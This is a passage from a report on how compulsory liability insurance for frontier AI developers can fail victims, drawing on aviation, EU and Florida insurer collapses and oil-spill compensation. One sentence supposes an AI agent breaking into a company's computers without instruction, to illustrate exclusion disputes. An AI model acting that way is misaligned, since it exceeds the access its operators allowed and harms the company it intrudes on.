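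Those promises failed for Mission, Integrity and Transit Casualty, which had spread much of their risk among hundreds of reinsurers in the United States and abroad. Some of these reinsurers became insolvent, and many others refused to pay, alleging that the three companies had fraudulently concealed information from them. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurer Stability Key When Choosing Coverage* (2012) quotes the investor Warren Buffett, who called cheap reinsurance "a fool's bargain". The article also explains that most American state guarantee funds protect people who buy policies directly and deliberately exclude insurers whose reinsurer has failed.

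An insurer can ask its reinsurer for collateral, such as a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay on demand. The collateral is only as reliable as the bank and the document, so somebody has to check with the bank that the letter is genuine and covers the whole sum. The crudest form of nominal cover is a forged certificate with no insurer behind it, which some ships have carried.

### Policies with ways out

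A rich insurer can also sell nominal cover if the policy's wording lets it avoid paying. A supervisor who checks only the insurer's accounts and the policy's stated limit won't notice the problem.

Some policies count legal costs towards their limit, which leaves less for victims as a case goes on. If such a policy has a $50 million limit and the defence costs $20 million, the victims share $30 million. Claims over a frontier model could use up a limit quickly, since the parties might have to argue about several countries' laws and why the model acted as it did. A single limit for the whole year creates a similar problem, because claims from an accident in March may leave nothing for victims of another in October.

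Exclusions remove some causes of loss altogether. Insurers often have good reasons for them, since a war can damage thousands of customers at once. Airlines can buy war cover separately, and one was quoted an extra 10% on top of its basic premium for it in 2016. For AI, though, the excluded causes overlap with the catastrophes that people most want insured. Weil and colleagues discuss terrorists using AI to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Terrorists effectively can't be made to pay damages, so the victims' best hope of compensation is a claim against the developer. If the developer's policy excludes terrorism, the insurer won't pay that claim.

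An exclusion for state-backed attacks adds a problem of proof. If hackers steal a model and use it to shut down a power grid, whether the insurer pays could depend on who employed the hackers, which governments may dispute for years. Exclusions for intentional acts are usually meant to stop people from insuring against their own deliberate wrongdoing, and it is unclear how they apply to an AI agent. If an agent breaks into a company's computers and nobody told it to, the insurer may argue that the break-in was deliberate, and the developer may argue that no person intended it. The victims would have to wait for a court to decide what the wording means.

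A policy can also end before the accident. Under many contracts, the insurer can cancel, or the policy ends automatically if the customer misses a premium. The regulator may still have January's certificate on file after the policy lapsed in June. A developer is most likely to miss a premium when it is short of money, which is also when it is least able to pay victims itself.

A pay-first clause, long used in shipowners' insurance, is more dangerous still. It commits the insurer only to reimburse compensation that the insured has already paid. That suits a company that can pay its victims and then claim the money back. But if the developer in the example owes $50 billion and goes bankrupt before paying anyone, its insurer might have $50 billion ready and still owe nothing, if a court enforces the clause as written. The insurer could then refuse to pay because the developer couldn't, which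 is the situation compulsory insurance exists to cover.

### LaMia Flight 2933

The insurance policy of LaMia, a small Bolivian charter airline, had several of these problems. On 29 November 2016, LaMia Flight 2933 ran out of fuel and crashed near Medellín, Colombia, killing 71 of the 77 people on board, including 19 members of the Brazilian football club Chapecoense.

In March 2016 the airline LaMia owed premiums on earlier policies and seemed to be short of money, according to emails in the English High Court's *Lamia Corporation SRL & Others v Tokio Marine Kiln Syndicates Limited* (2022). It hoped that one charter flight for a football team would win it more business. It paid the debt in early April and, to keep the new premium down, asked for the least cover that the regulations allowed.

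The broker, Aon, quoted $132,000 for a limit of $50 million. LaMia asked about $25 million, which cost $125,000. Aon told the airline that the lower limit would save it only $7,000, that $25 million was low for the number of seats on the aircraft, and that it should buy as much as it could. LaMia still bought the $25 million limit, which was the legal minimum. This is close to what Shavell's model predicts, since the airline would have got little of the benefit from paying $7,000 more to double the money available to its passengers.

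The policy also excluded Colombia unless the underwriters agreed to a flight there. On 11 May 2016, LaMia told its local broker that it was due to fly a football team to Medellín the following week and asked how to proceed. The insurer nevertheless issued the policy with the Colombian exclusion the next day. Six months later, the airline flew Chapecoense to the same city.

López-Oliva, Vargas-Chaves and Alarcón-Peña (2025), in *El siniestro aéreo del Chapecoense y los problemas derivados*, identify three ways in which aviation insurance can fail victims: there may be no valid policy, the policy may have ended automatically because a premium was unpaid, or an exclusion may apply. They argue that these failures combined in the LaMia case and that poor official supervision made them worse. The victims were not parties to the contract and could not have known its terms. Strict liability gave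 them a right to compensation, but the insurance didn't cover it.

Almost two years later, in October 2018, the families were still demanding payment, and relatives travelled to Santa Cruz in Bolivia to press their claims, according to the Associated Press' *Families of Chapecoense air crash victims demand indemnity* (2018). The families' American lawyers won a judgment of about $844 million against LaMia and tried to enforce it against Aon and the lead reinsurer, Tokio Marine Kiln, according to *Enforcement of judgment case following major plane crash* by Penningtons Manches Cooper, the families' English lawyers. The policy's $25 million limit is about 3% of that sum, so most of the loss would have been uninsured even if nobody had disputed the cover.

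Aon and the reinsurers asked the High Court in London for an injunction to stop the victims from pursuing them in the United States. City AM's *Plane crash victims seek £750m damages from insurers via High Court lawsuit* describes the victims' attempt to overturn it. A Brazilian Senate inquiry also tried to arrange a settlement. Chubb, another of the reinsurers, told the inquiry in a 2021 letter, *Resumo do resseguro da Bisa Seguros y Reaseguros SA*, that it would support a fair agreement led by Tokio Marine, within the limits of its own share. A "humanitarian fund" offered the families money, but The Brazilian Report counted 24 families that had joined and 44 that had not.

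The fault lay in the policy's exclusions, not in a shortage of capital. A Bolivian insurer, Bisa, had issued the policy and reinsured all of it with 13 London underwriters. The judge noted a suggestion that this was fronting but made no finding. A regulator who checked only whether the money existed could have approved the policy. To find the fault, an official would have had to compare the exclusions with the airline's flight plans, a kind of record that AI developers don't file.

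## How do differences between national insurance markets let weak insurers in?

Governments supervise insurers country by country, and in the United States state by state, so a developer can seek out the most lenient supervisor. Europe and Florida have long relied on others to judge insurers, and in both places insurers failed and left claims unpaid.

### What supervisors control

An insurance supervisor licenses insurers and can withdraw their licences. It sets how much capital an insurer must hold beyond its reserves, which are the money set aside for everything it expects to pay. It also checks those reserves and decides how far the insurer may count on its reinsurers. Some supervisors review policy wording too, as American state regulators did when insurers asked to exclude AI.

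An insurer's capital depends on its reserves, which are estimates of what its claims will cost. An insurer with $1 billion of assets and $800 million of reserves has $200 million of capital. If its supervisor decides that the claims will cost $1.1 billion, the insurer is insolvent, even though its assets haven't changed. Capital also depends on reinsurance, because an insurer may deduct what it expects its reinsurers to pay. A lenient supervisor can therefore make a weak insurer look sound without changing the capital rules, by accepting low reserves or doubtful reinsurance.

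### Capital tests and one enormous risk

The EU's Solvency II rules, in force since 2016, require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer can calculate this amount with a standard formula or with its own "internal model", which the supervisor has to authorise, according to the European Court of Auditors. Other regulatory systems use different tests.

| System | Main capital test |
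|---|---|
| EU (Solvency II) | Capital covers any yearly loss up to one with a 1-in-200 chance of being exceeded |
| US states (risk-based capital) | Fixed percentages of assets, premiums and reserves, plus a charge for hurricanes and earthquakes; regulators step in as capital falls towards the result |
| China (C-ROSS) | Capital of at least 100% of a formula requirement, with the best-quality capital at least 50% of it, and an overall risk rating of B or better |
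| Bermuda, commercial insurers | Capital covers the average loss in the worst 1% of years |
| Bermuda, captives that insure only their owner | A much lighter test, with a minimum that can be as low as $120,000 |

These tests work best for an insurer with many policies and a long record of claims. Suppose an insurer's only policy covers one AI developer for $50 billion. If the insurer puts the chance of a claim at 1% a year, a 1-in-200 test requires the whole $50 billion. If it puts the chance at 0.4%, the same test requires nothing, because the claim is then expected less than once in 200 years. Bermuda's test for commercial insurers is harder to avoid because it uses the average loss in the worst 1% of years. At a 0.4% chance, the claim falls in two-fifths of those years, so the average loss is $20 billion.

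AI is too new for any claims record to show whether the chance of a large loss is 1% or 0.4%. In the 1970s, estimates for nuclear reactors differed by a factor of 50. An insurer that chooses the lower figure can hold $50 billion less capital under the 1-in-200 test, and a supervisor who doubts the figure has little evidence to dispute it.

Standard formulas avoid this sudden drop, but they base required capital mostly on premiums and reserves, on the assumption that insurers charge more for riskier policies. As a result, the more an insurer underprices a risk, the less capital it has to hold. If the requirement is 40% of the premium, the sound insurer in the earlier example of a $50 billion policy would need $200 million of capital, because it asked for a premium of $500 million. The weak insurer asked for $5 million, so it would need only $2 million.

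Many American states have a cruder rule that suits this case better. It stops an insurer from keeping more than a tenth of its capital at risk on any one policy. An insurer with $500 million in capital could keep only $50 million of the risk on a $50 billion policy and would have to reinsure the rest, so the policy would be about as reliable as the reinsurers.

### Local licences and state-owned insurers

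Many countries allow their businesses to buy insurance only from insurers that hold a local licence. This rule keeps premiums in the country and gives the local supervisor power over the policy's wording. If a country applied the rule to AI developers, its supervisor could reject a policy that excluded the most likely catastrophes.

But few national markets could carry a $10 billion policy, so local insurers would have to pass nearly all the risk to reinsurers abroad, an arrangement called fronting. The local supervisor would then depend on the reinsurers' supervisors to make sure that almost all of the money could be paid. Victims might be worse off than with a policy from a foreign insurer, because they usually have no contract with the reinsurer and can't claim from it directly.

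The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the EU's national supervisors, has warned about reinsurers from countries whose rules the EU doesn't treat as equivalent to Solvency II. It wants insurers to check how much risk such a contract really removes, according to Insurance Business' *EIOPA's expectations on the oversight of reinsurance with third-country reinsurers*. It also expects them to keep checking after they sign. A cut in the reinsurer's rating may call into question whether the insurer can still count the contract in its capital calculation, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EIOPA consults on supervisory expectations of reinsurance from third-country reinsurers*. An AI catastrophe could cause such a cut just when the insurer most needed the reinsurance.

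A state-owned insurer is even harder to judge from its accounts. A thinly capitalised one could still pay its claims if its government gave it more money after a disaster, but the government might not do so. The same government may supervise the insurer and own or favour the developer it insures. For example, a foreign regulator assessing a very large policy from China's PICC would need to predict what the Chinese government would do for victims abroad. A written state guarantee would make that easier, though the regulator would still have to trust the government to honour it during a diplomatic dispute.

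### Europe's single licence

An insurer licensed in one country of the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) can sell in all of them. About 11% of the area's premiums come from cross-border business, according to EIOPA's (2025) reply to the European Commission. The supervisor in the insurer's home country oversees its finances and product design. Supervisors in the other countries where it sells, the host countries, mostly oversee how it sells its products.

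Under this arrangement, the home supervisor is supposed to protect people in other countries, but EIOPA can't force it to. Since 2017, EIOPA has run 27 "collaboration platforms" to coordinate supervisors on particular cross-border cases, but these work only if the national authorities agree to take part and share information. EIOPA has twice used its strongest procedure, which is for breaches of EU law, but even that can end in non-binding advice. EIOPA reports that in some cases its board, which is made up of the national supervisors, agreed that supervision had seriously failed, but the companies kept selling policies and collecting premiums.

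Host supervisors may step in when the home supervisor doesn't, but they rarely coordinate. In 2018, the European Court of Auditors recommended that EIOPA work with EU legislators on "systemic weaknesses" in cross-border supervision. Revised rules let EIOPA settle disputes between supervisors with binding decisions, but only if a supervisor asks it to mediate. In 2025, most of EIOPA's board wanted stronger tools, but only a few members wanted joint EU-level supervision of insurers that do most of their business abroad.

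Several insurers that sold heavily outside their home country failed under this system. Gable, a Liechtenstein insurer, went bankrupt in 2016 with a £59 million capital shortfall. Insurance Times' *A Lloyd's insurer and specialist broker among companies chased* put the claims still owed to its policyholders at around £161 million. Gable had 130,000 policyholders in 11 countries, more than 60,000 of them in the United Kingdom, according to Insurance Post's *Gable had 60,000 UK policyholders when it collapsed*. The Danish guarantee fund later sought about £8 million from other companies, including Barbican, which had reinsured part of Gable's business.

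Two Danish insurers failed in 2018. Alpha went bankrupt in May, and Qudos, which had no credit rating, collapsed later that year. Alpha's troubles were linked to those of CBL Insurance, a New Zealand company with a NZ$100 million shortfall in its reserves. New Zealand's central bank put CBL into interim liquidation because it feared the company would make more unauthorised payments abroad. Insurance Times' *CBL under fire from regulator for payments to unrated Alpha Insurance A/S* reports that earlier ones had gone to Alpha. CBL's Irish affiliate, CBL Insurance Europe, went into administration in March 2018. In December 2019, the Irish central bank ordered it to stop paying claims, according to the notice in *CBL Insurance Europe Dac*, from the UK's Financial Services Compensation Scheme.

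The British scheme paid many of the customers that these supervisors had failed to protect. Insurance Age's *Alpha, Enterprise and Gable failures set FSCS back £276m* gives the cost as £54 million for Alpha, £57 million for Gable and £165 million for Enterprise, a Gibraltar insurer. British financial firms fund the scheme through levies, so they paid for failures of supervision in Copenhagen, Vaduz and Gibraltar. The scheme protected most individuals with CBL Insurance Europe policies, but it covered businesses only if their turnover was below £1 million.

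### Gaps between guarantee funds

A policyholder protection fund can cover policies from every insurer licensed in its country, wherever the customer lives, or policies sold to people in its country, wherever the insurer comes from. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors calls these the home and host principles in its *Issues Paper on roles and functioning of policyholder protection schemes (PPSs)* (2023). Customers of a foreign insurer are unprotected when the insurer's country covers only its own residents and their own country covers only its own insurers. After a run of insurer failures, in January 2019 Denmark stopped guaranteeing customers abroad, as Insurance Times reported when Qudos collapsed. From then on, a British customer of a Danish insurer depended entirely on British rules for protection.

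EIOPA's *Advice on Minimum Common Standards for Insurance Guarantee Schemes in the EU* (2026), a consultation version, describes the same gap after the failure of FWU, a life insurer in Luxembourg. National funds in other countries didn't cover FWU's customers there, though they would have covered the same policy from a domestic company. Some EU countries have no fund at all. When Gefion, another Danish insurer, failed, customers without a fund had to wait for the insolvency proceedings, and even those with one sometimes received only part of their claims.

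The lack of a guarantee fund doesn't always lead to large losses. BEUC's *Insurance Guarantee Schemes* (2026), a factsheet from the European consumers' organisation, reports that the failure of Element left 320,000 German consumers without protection. EIOPA says that Solvency II and national measures nevertheless prevented significant losses among them.

Most people injured in an AI accident would not be policyholders. EIOPA has advised since 2020 that even when a guarantee fund doesn't cover a large company, outsiders with claims against that company, such as the victims of a plane crash, should be able to claim from the fund. EU governments have not yet agreed on common rules for guarantee funds outside motor insurance.

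American guaranty funds are older but small for this purpose. Each state has one, which typically pays up to about $300,000 per claimant (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, 2025). If an AI failure did $50 billion of damage, spread equally over 10,000 businesses, the funds would owe them $3 billion, or 6% of the loss. The funds also exclude "non-admitted" insurers, which lack a state licence and typically take on risks that licensed insurers refuse. Frontier AI could easily end up covered by these insurers. American home insurance is already moving into the less protected non-admitted market as climate losses grow, according to *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026).

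Most state funds raise their money after an insurer fails, by charging the insurers that survive. Abramson and colleagues compared how the same sound insurers behaved in states where a failed insurer had operated and in states where it had not. The sound insurers sold less, and were more likely to leave, in the states where they would have to pay for the failure. The researchers found no significant effect in New York, where insurers' payments to the fund don't depend on failures. A fund for AI cover that collected money only after failures could give the strongest insurers a reason to leave the market just after the weakest had failed.

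### Motor insurance in Romania

Romania requires drivers to insure against the harm they do to others, and two of the companies that sold this cover collapsed within two years. City Insurance lost its licence in 2021. It had been the country's largest motor insurer in 2019, according to Insurance Business' *EIOPA report puts Euroins shortfall at up to €581 million*. Euroins Romania lost its licence on 17 March 2023. That August, the government had to issue an emergency ordinance to keep the bankrupt insurer's policies valid for another 90 days, according to CMS Law-Now's *Romania extends insurance policies from Euroins Romania to avoid market consequences* (2023).

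Euroins Romania held a Romanian licence, but much of its solvency depended on a contract in Bulgaria. It belonged to a Bulgarian group and had passed part of its motor business to reinsurers under "quota share" contracts, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of premiums and claims. One of these contracts was with EIG Re, a reinsurer in the same group.

A quota share can transfer less risk than its stated percentage implies. Suppose an insurer reinsures 80% of its business and claims come to €300 million. Without a cap, the reinsurer would pay €240 million and the insurer €60 million. If the contract caps the reinsurer's payments at €90 million, the insurer must pay €210 million. In 2026 EIOPA consulted on guidance about such limits and about commissions that vary with claims, which can have a similar effect.

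*Euroins v EIOPA* (Board of Appeal of the European Supervisory Authorities, 2023) describes a disagreement between the Romanian and Bulgarian supervisors about Euroins. In January 2023 the Romanian authority asked EIOPA for its view of the quota share treaty and of how Euroins calculated its reserves. In February the Bulgarian authority, which supervised the group, complained about the Romanian authority's actions and proposed an outside review. According to Euroins, the Bulgarian authority had also confirmed that EIG Re was solvent and that its contract made the Romanian company solvent too. The Romanian authority withdrew the Romanian company's licence anyway, 11 days before EIOPA finished its assessment.

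EIOPA put the shortfall in Euroins's motor reserves at €550 million to €581 million as of September 2022. The assessment was not binding, and it stayed confidential for three years until EIOPA (2026) published it. Insurance Business, whose account leans towards Euroins, criticises the assessment for several reasons. EIOPA used figures that Euroins had reported to the Romanian authority, without asking the company for its own. It also followed the Romanian authority's decision that the reinsurance contracts no longer met the rules. The Romanian authority made that decision shortly before it acted against Euroins, and both authorities had accepted such contracts in 2021. Following the decision may have led EIOPA to undervalue Euroins's assets by €250 million to €300 million. Subtracting the full €300 million would still leave a shortfall of at least €250 million, though faster claims settlement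 may have reduced that by some tens of millions.

An actuarial report for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) found no gap and judged the reinsurance valid, according to a European Parliament member's question, *A full review of the EIOPA report on Euroins Romania* (Roos, 2024). The EBRD had no more claim to neutrality than the two supervisors, because it had joined the Bulgarian owner in proposing a rescue (Romania Insider, *EBRD says no problem with Romanian subsidiary of Bulgarian insurer Euroins*). Euroins is seeking more than €500 million from Romania in arbitration.

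Professionals who examined the same company reached answers more than half a billion euros apart, even though motor claims are about as well understood as any in insurance. It is unclear who was right. Much of the difference came from whether they counted a reinsurance contract. Although the insurer was licensed in Romania, the Romanian authority still had to judge a company in Bulgaria.

### Home insurance in Florida

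*When Insurers Exit* (Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2024) studies Florida's home insurance market, where the buyers of insured mortgages relied on rating agencies to check the insurers. As hurricane losses grew, large national insurers cancelled policies in the state's riskiest areas. Smaller companies replaced them, most of them rated by Demotech, an agency that entered the home insurance market in the 1990s. By 2018 those companies had more than half the market.

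The researchers combined each insurer's sales by county from 2009 to 2018 with its accounts, its ratings and local mortgage records. The average Demotech-rated insurer had $300 million of assets, a tenth of the average for insurers rated only by the older agencies, AM Best and Standard & Poor's. It passed nearly half its premiums to reinsurers, while the average for the other group was less than 15%. Its ratio of capital to the regulatory requirement was 57% lower than the other group's, though still above the legal minimum. Between 2009 and 2022, 19% of the Demotech-rated insurers failed and none of the others did.

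Demotech's ratings gave little warning of insolvency. Nearly all were A or better, which by the agency's own estimates meant a 2% to 10% chance of default over ten years. Insurers pay for their ratings and can choose the agency. The American Prospect's *New Reforms, Same Old Florida Home Insurance Market* (2025) counts 17 insurers that became insolvent within a year of receiving an A from Demotech between 2017 and 2025.

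Sastry and colleagues built a statistical model of AM Best's ratings, using features such as size, debt and reinsurance, to estimate how a stricter agency might have rated these companies. The model explains close to 60% of the variation in the real ratings, so its estimate for any single company is rough. It implies that about 67% of the Demotech-rated insurers would have missed the minimum rating set by Freddie Mac, and 21% the one set by Fannie Mae. These two government-sponsored companies buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages.

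One such insurer, Magnolia, opened in Florida in April 2008 with an A rating from Demotech. By the end of the year it had taken over more than 100,000 policies from the state-run insurer, disproportionately in risky coastal counties. Its rating under the model would have been B-minus. A court put it into liquidation in April 2010.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted these insurers because their rules named Demotech as an approved agency and required only a minimum grade. They charged lenders no extra for mortgages on houses with fragile insurers, so a bank that worried about an insurer could sell the mortgage and pass on the risk. The researchers tested this with a programme in which Florida moved policies from its state-run insurer to private companies, over 95% of them Demotech-rated. The households stayed the same and only their insurer changed. Where more policies moved, lenders sold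 more of their existing mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though a 1% rise in transfers raised sales by only 0.03%.

The lenders' treatment of new loans is stronger evidence that they understood the risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can't buy mortgages above a certain size, so banks more often keep those "jumbo" loans. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, lenders refused jumbo applications two percentage points more often in counties with more exposure to failing insurers. In those counties, the same lenders didn't become stricter with slightly smaller loans, which they could sell to pass on the risk.

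That neglect led to more defaults after Irma. They rose by 0.27 percentage points among mortgages just below the size limit, a 70% increase on the usual rate, and didn't rise among those just above it. The researchers estimate that fragile insurers account for about 16% of the expected losses of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which are backed by taxpayers.

State supervision didn't correct this. By law, a state regulator must examine an insurer's finances at least once every five years, and may do so more often. Florida's regulator examined the Demotech-rated companies hardly more often than the safer ones. Closing the weak insurers would also have been awkward, because their customers would have returned to the state-run insurer that Florida was trying to shrink.

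### A few very large policies

If an AI treaty let each country vouch for its own insurers, the licensing country could pass the risk of a weak insurer to others, as Florida's lenders did when they could sell the loan. It would also have less evidence of weakness than any supervisor in Romania or Florida. Motor and home insurers pay claims every week, so late payments and complaints give some warning, but an AI insurer might have no claims to pay for years, and until then its payment record would not show whether it was sound.

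On the other hand, there would be few policies to check. Magnolia alone had more than 100,000, while the world's frontier developers might need only a few dozen between them. An official could read every policy, call each reinsurer and ask what would happen if the full limit had to be paid. The country where the developer sells its services could do this itself instead of relying on a rating or on the country that licensed the insurer.

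Political pressure on supervisors might be worse in AI insurance, though. Romania found it hard to let a bankrupt insurer's policies lapse because too many drivers depended on them. A supervisor that rejected an AI insurer might leave only one customer without cover, but that customer could be the country's leading AI company.

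## What does shipping show about compulsory cover across borders?

Treaties have required oil tankers to carry liability insurance since the 1970s. A tanker can be registered in one country, insured in a second and pollute the beaches of a third. People on that coast then depend on foreign officials and a foreign insurer, as victims of an AI accident might. The system has paid tens of thousands of claims, including some after the insurer refused to pay anything.

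### Who pays for an oil spill

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran onto rocks off Cornwall, and its oil reached English and French beaches. The Danish Maritime Authority traces today's system to that disaster, according to MarineLink's *Wakashio Spill Highlights Importance of Adopting Latest International Legal Instruments*. Governments agreed on the Civil Liability Convention in 1969 and on a treaty for an international fund in 1971, and they revised both in 1992. (A similar treaty for hazardous cargoes has still not taken effect.)

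The 1992 convention makes a ship's registered owner strictly liable for oil pollution, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. In return, it caps what the owner must pay. The caps are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, each worth roughly $1.40. The *Actio Regulatory Analysis* gives the cap as 4.51 million SDR for ships of up to 5,000 gross tons, a measure of a ship's volume. The cap rises by 631 SDR for each extra ton, to a maximum of 89.77 million. For a ship of 100,000 gross tons, it is about 64.5 million SDR, or $90 million.

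A big spill can cost far more than that. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), an organisation run by governments, pay what the owner's share doesn't cover, up to their own limits.

| Layer | Who provides the money | Most that victims can collect for one spill, including the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Liability Convention | Shipowner and its insurer | 4.51 million to 89.77 million SDR, depending on the ship's size |
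| 1992 Fund | Oil importers in 123 member states | 203 million SDR |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil importers in 34 of those states | 750 million SDR |

Companies that receive oil by sea fund both upper layers through levies, as the UK P&I Club's *Circular 01/26* (2026) explains. A company contributes if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes a year. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the organisation has paid £823 million in compensation since 1978 and dealt with more than 150 incidents. Importers in India, Japan and South Korea received 37% of the oil that counted towards the levy in 2024, so they would bear about that share of the cost of a spill in any member state.

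The fund often pays most of the compensation even when the insurer is solvent. The *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999. Ten years later, claimants had received €12.8 million from the ship's insurer and €116.9 million from the fund, according to the IOPC Funds' *Incidents 2009* (2010). The low cap on liability keeps the insurance affordable, but because of it the *Erika*'s owner and insurer paid only a tenth of the compensation.

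### From certificate to claim

The convention requires insurance for any ship that carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo. It works in four steps:

1. The insurer gives the shipowner a "blue card", a document confirming that the policy meets the convention's requirements.
2. The owner takes the blue card to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, which issues an official certificate.
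3. The ship carries the certificate, and officials in any member state's port can inspect it. They must demand the same cover from ships whose flag state hasn't joined the convention.
4. After a spill, victims can claim directly from the insurer.

Under this right of direct action, the insurer can refuse to pay victims if the owner caused the spill deliberately, but it can't use the other defences it would have against the owner, such as a clause requiring the owner to pay victims first. A similar rule might have helped the families of LaMia's passengers, because the airline's insurers relied on an exclusion in its policy.

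Courts have sometimes read these duties broadly. Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* describes a ruling that the 2,000-tonne threshold refers to what a ship can carry, not what it had on board, which left the insurers liable. In 2016 the Spanish Supreme Court went further over the 2002 *Prestige* spill off Spain, ruling that the owner had lost the protection of the cap and that the insurer was liable up to its policy limit of $1 billion (IOPC Funds, 2023). The fund still listed the case as open at the end of 2025.

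### Insurers that shipowners own

Most large shipowners buy liability cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers. Twelve of these clubs form the International Group, which by the usual estimate covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Members pay contributions known as calls, and a club can generally make a further call if claims exceed what it has collected.

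The clubs also share large losses with each other. Suppose each club keeps the first $10 million of any claim, and a member of one club causes a $60 million spill. That club pays $10 million, and all twelve divide the other $50 million by an agreed formula. The clubs buy reinsurance together for still larger claims. A club that accepts careless shipowners costs the other eleven money, so they have a reason to watch whom it insures. The mutual that Trout suggests for AI developers would work the same way, but only a handful of members would share a loss that might be a hundred times larger.

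Sanctions can leave a gap even in this cover. In its *Annual Review 2015/16*, the International Group of P&I Clubs said it was still looking for a permanent solution to the risk that sanctions would leave it short of reinsurance money.

States trust the clubs enough to skip some checks. When a new duty to insure seafarers was about to begin, West P&I (2016), one of the twelve clubs, expected states to accept the clubs' certificates without examining the clubs' finances, as they already did with blue cards. This saves officials a lot of work and lets them concentrate on insurers outside the Group.

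The clubs and their members also pay more than the convention requires. Under a voluntary agreement, owners of small tankers repay the fund for compensation above their legal cap, up to 20 million SDR. The *Terranova*, a tanker of 498 gross tons, sank in Manila Bay in July 2024. Its owner's legal cap is 4.51 million SDR, but under the agreement the owner and its club, Steamship Mutual, will cover up to 20 million. The clubs have an interest in keeping costs balanced between shipowners and oil importers, because governments could otherwise raise the caps. The agreement calls for a correction if either side has borne more than 60% of the cost of claims over ten years. A review in 2016 found that shipowners had borne 86%, but nobody made a correction because one large case was unfinished.

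### The *Nesa R3*

On 19 June 2013 the *Nesa R3*, a 32-year-old tanker of 856 gross tons, sank about 1.4 nautical miles off Muscat, Oman. The captain died. More than 250 tonnes of the ship's bitumen escaped and affected about 40 kilometres of shoreline. The ship was registered in Saint Kitts and Nevis, and its cargo came from Iran. Its insurer, the Indian Ocean Ship Owners Mutual P&I Club of Sri Lanka, did not belong to the International Group of P&I Clubs.

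The insurer refused to consider any claims because the cargo was Iranian, according to IOPC Funds (2025). The shipowner, Welance Marine, didn't pay either. In October 2013 the fund's executive committee authorised it to compensate the victims and then claim the money back from the owner and insurer.

Claimants filed 33 claims worth 5.9 million Omani rials for clean-up, wreck surveys, environmental monitoring and lost income. The fund rejected five and settled the other 28, paying about 3.5 million rials (£6.7 million) in total. Oman's government sued the owner and the insurer, and the fund joined the case in February 2016. In December 2018 the fund and the government settled Oman's own claims out of court.

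In January 2023, an appeal court in Muscat ordered the owner and insurer to repay the fund in full. The insurer objected, and the Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeal court. By then the fund had investigated both companies and found that neither had enough money to cover the claims. It considered dropping its case, but its lawyers advised that even this would require a hearing and notice to the defendants, whom the court was having trouble serving. In November 2025, more than 12 years after the sinking, the fund was still waiting for a judgment and didn't expect to recover anything.

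The owner's liability was capped at about 2.65 million rials at the exchange rate the fund used. A sound insurer would have paid that much, leaving the fund to pay about 0.88 million. Because neither the owner nor the insurer paid, the fund's bill was roughly four times as large. But the *Nesa R3* was carrying only 840 tonnes of oil and was probably too small for the convention to require insurance.

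The fund made the people of Oman much better off. But the owner and insurer lost little by being underfunded, because oil importers in other countries paid instead. Such a fund protects victims from a weak insurer but does nothing to make the insured party more careful. It may even give the victims' government less reason to check certificates, since other countries will bear most of the cost of a bad one.

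In a later case, there was no insurer to sue. In February 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* capsized and sank off Tobago while the tug *Solo Creed* was towing it, and an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil polluted Tobago and the Dutch island of Bonaire. The barge's flag state is unknown. Investigators still can't establish who owned it, partly because someone had submitted unverified documents to a ship registry. Angola arrested the tug that May, but it escaped in November and is still missing. By the end of 2025, the fund had received claims for $48.5 million and paid about $6.5 million. Trinidad and Tobago received no oil in 2024 that counted towards the levy, so the money comes almost entirely from importers in other countries.

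### Sanctioned oil and false papers

Western sanctions on Iran and Russia have pushed many tankers away from the established insurers. Many of the International Group's clubs can no longer insure ships carrying Russian crude as they once did. The IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2025) estimates that the "shadow fleet", the ships that carry sanctioned oil and often hide their movements, numbers between 600 and 1,100. Many of these ships are old, and it is unclear who owns them. The Funds' director, Gaute Sivertsen, has warned of tankers with little or no insurance, but the organisation does not say how many there are.

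It would be hard to count the ships that Russian insurers cover, because one of the major ones doesn't publish a list. In 2022 Russia guaranteed that its insurers' blue cards, which are proof of a ship's insurance, were valid. They may be, but the EU and Britain have sanctioned some of those insurers, and it is unclear whether a victim in Britain could legally accept their money. Sanctions could also prevent an AI developer's insurer from compensating victims, even if it were solvent and willing to pay.

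Russia blames the sanctions for damaging the compensation system, and they did drive ships from strong insurers towards weak ones. But they didn't force anyone to sail a badly maintained tanker or transmit a false position. The fund would probably have to pay for a spill from an uninsured ship of this kind unless the spill resulted from hostilities, according to Insurance Day's *Oil industry scheme may have to pay for uninsured shadow fleet spill*.

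These ships still need insurance papers. Even Iranian and Russian ports turn away ships without them, according to David Tannenbaum, a former sanctions specialist at the US Treasury. A duty to show a certificate therefore creates demand for certificates, even from insurers that cannot pay claims.

Ro Marine, a firm registered in Norway, met some of that demand. It supplied insurance papers for more than 250 ships from a nonexistent office and showed no evidence of assets to pay a claim, according to Norwegian and Danish media cited by TradeWinds. A Russian from St Petersburg reportedly ran it. Reuters reported in *Firm Issued Fake Insurance for Russian Oil Tankers, Norway's FSA Says* (2025) that Norway's financial regulator had concluded the insurance was bogus. Four people face charges. Ro Marine denied violating sanctions.

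Countries around the Baltic had begun checking tankers' insurance by then. They found seven ships with Ro Marine papers, which officials accepted at the time because the firm had a Norwegian address, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Uncovers Russian Scheme for Marine Insurance Fraud*. The forgers relied on the reputation of Norway's supervisors, and a call to those supervisors would have exposed them.

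### Maritime Mutual

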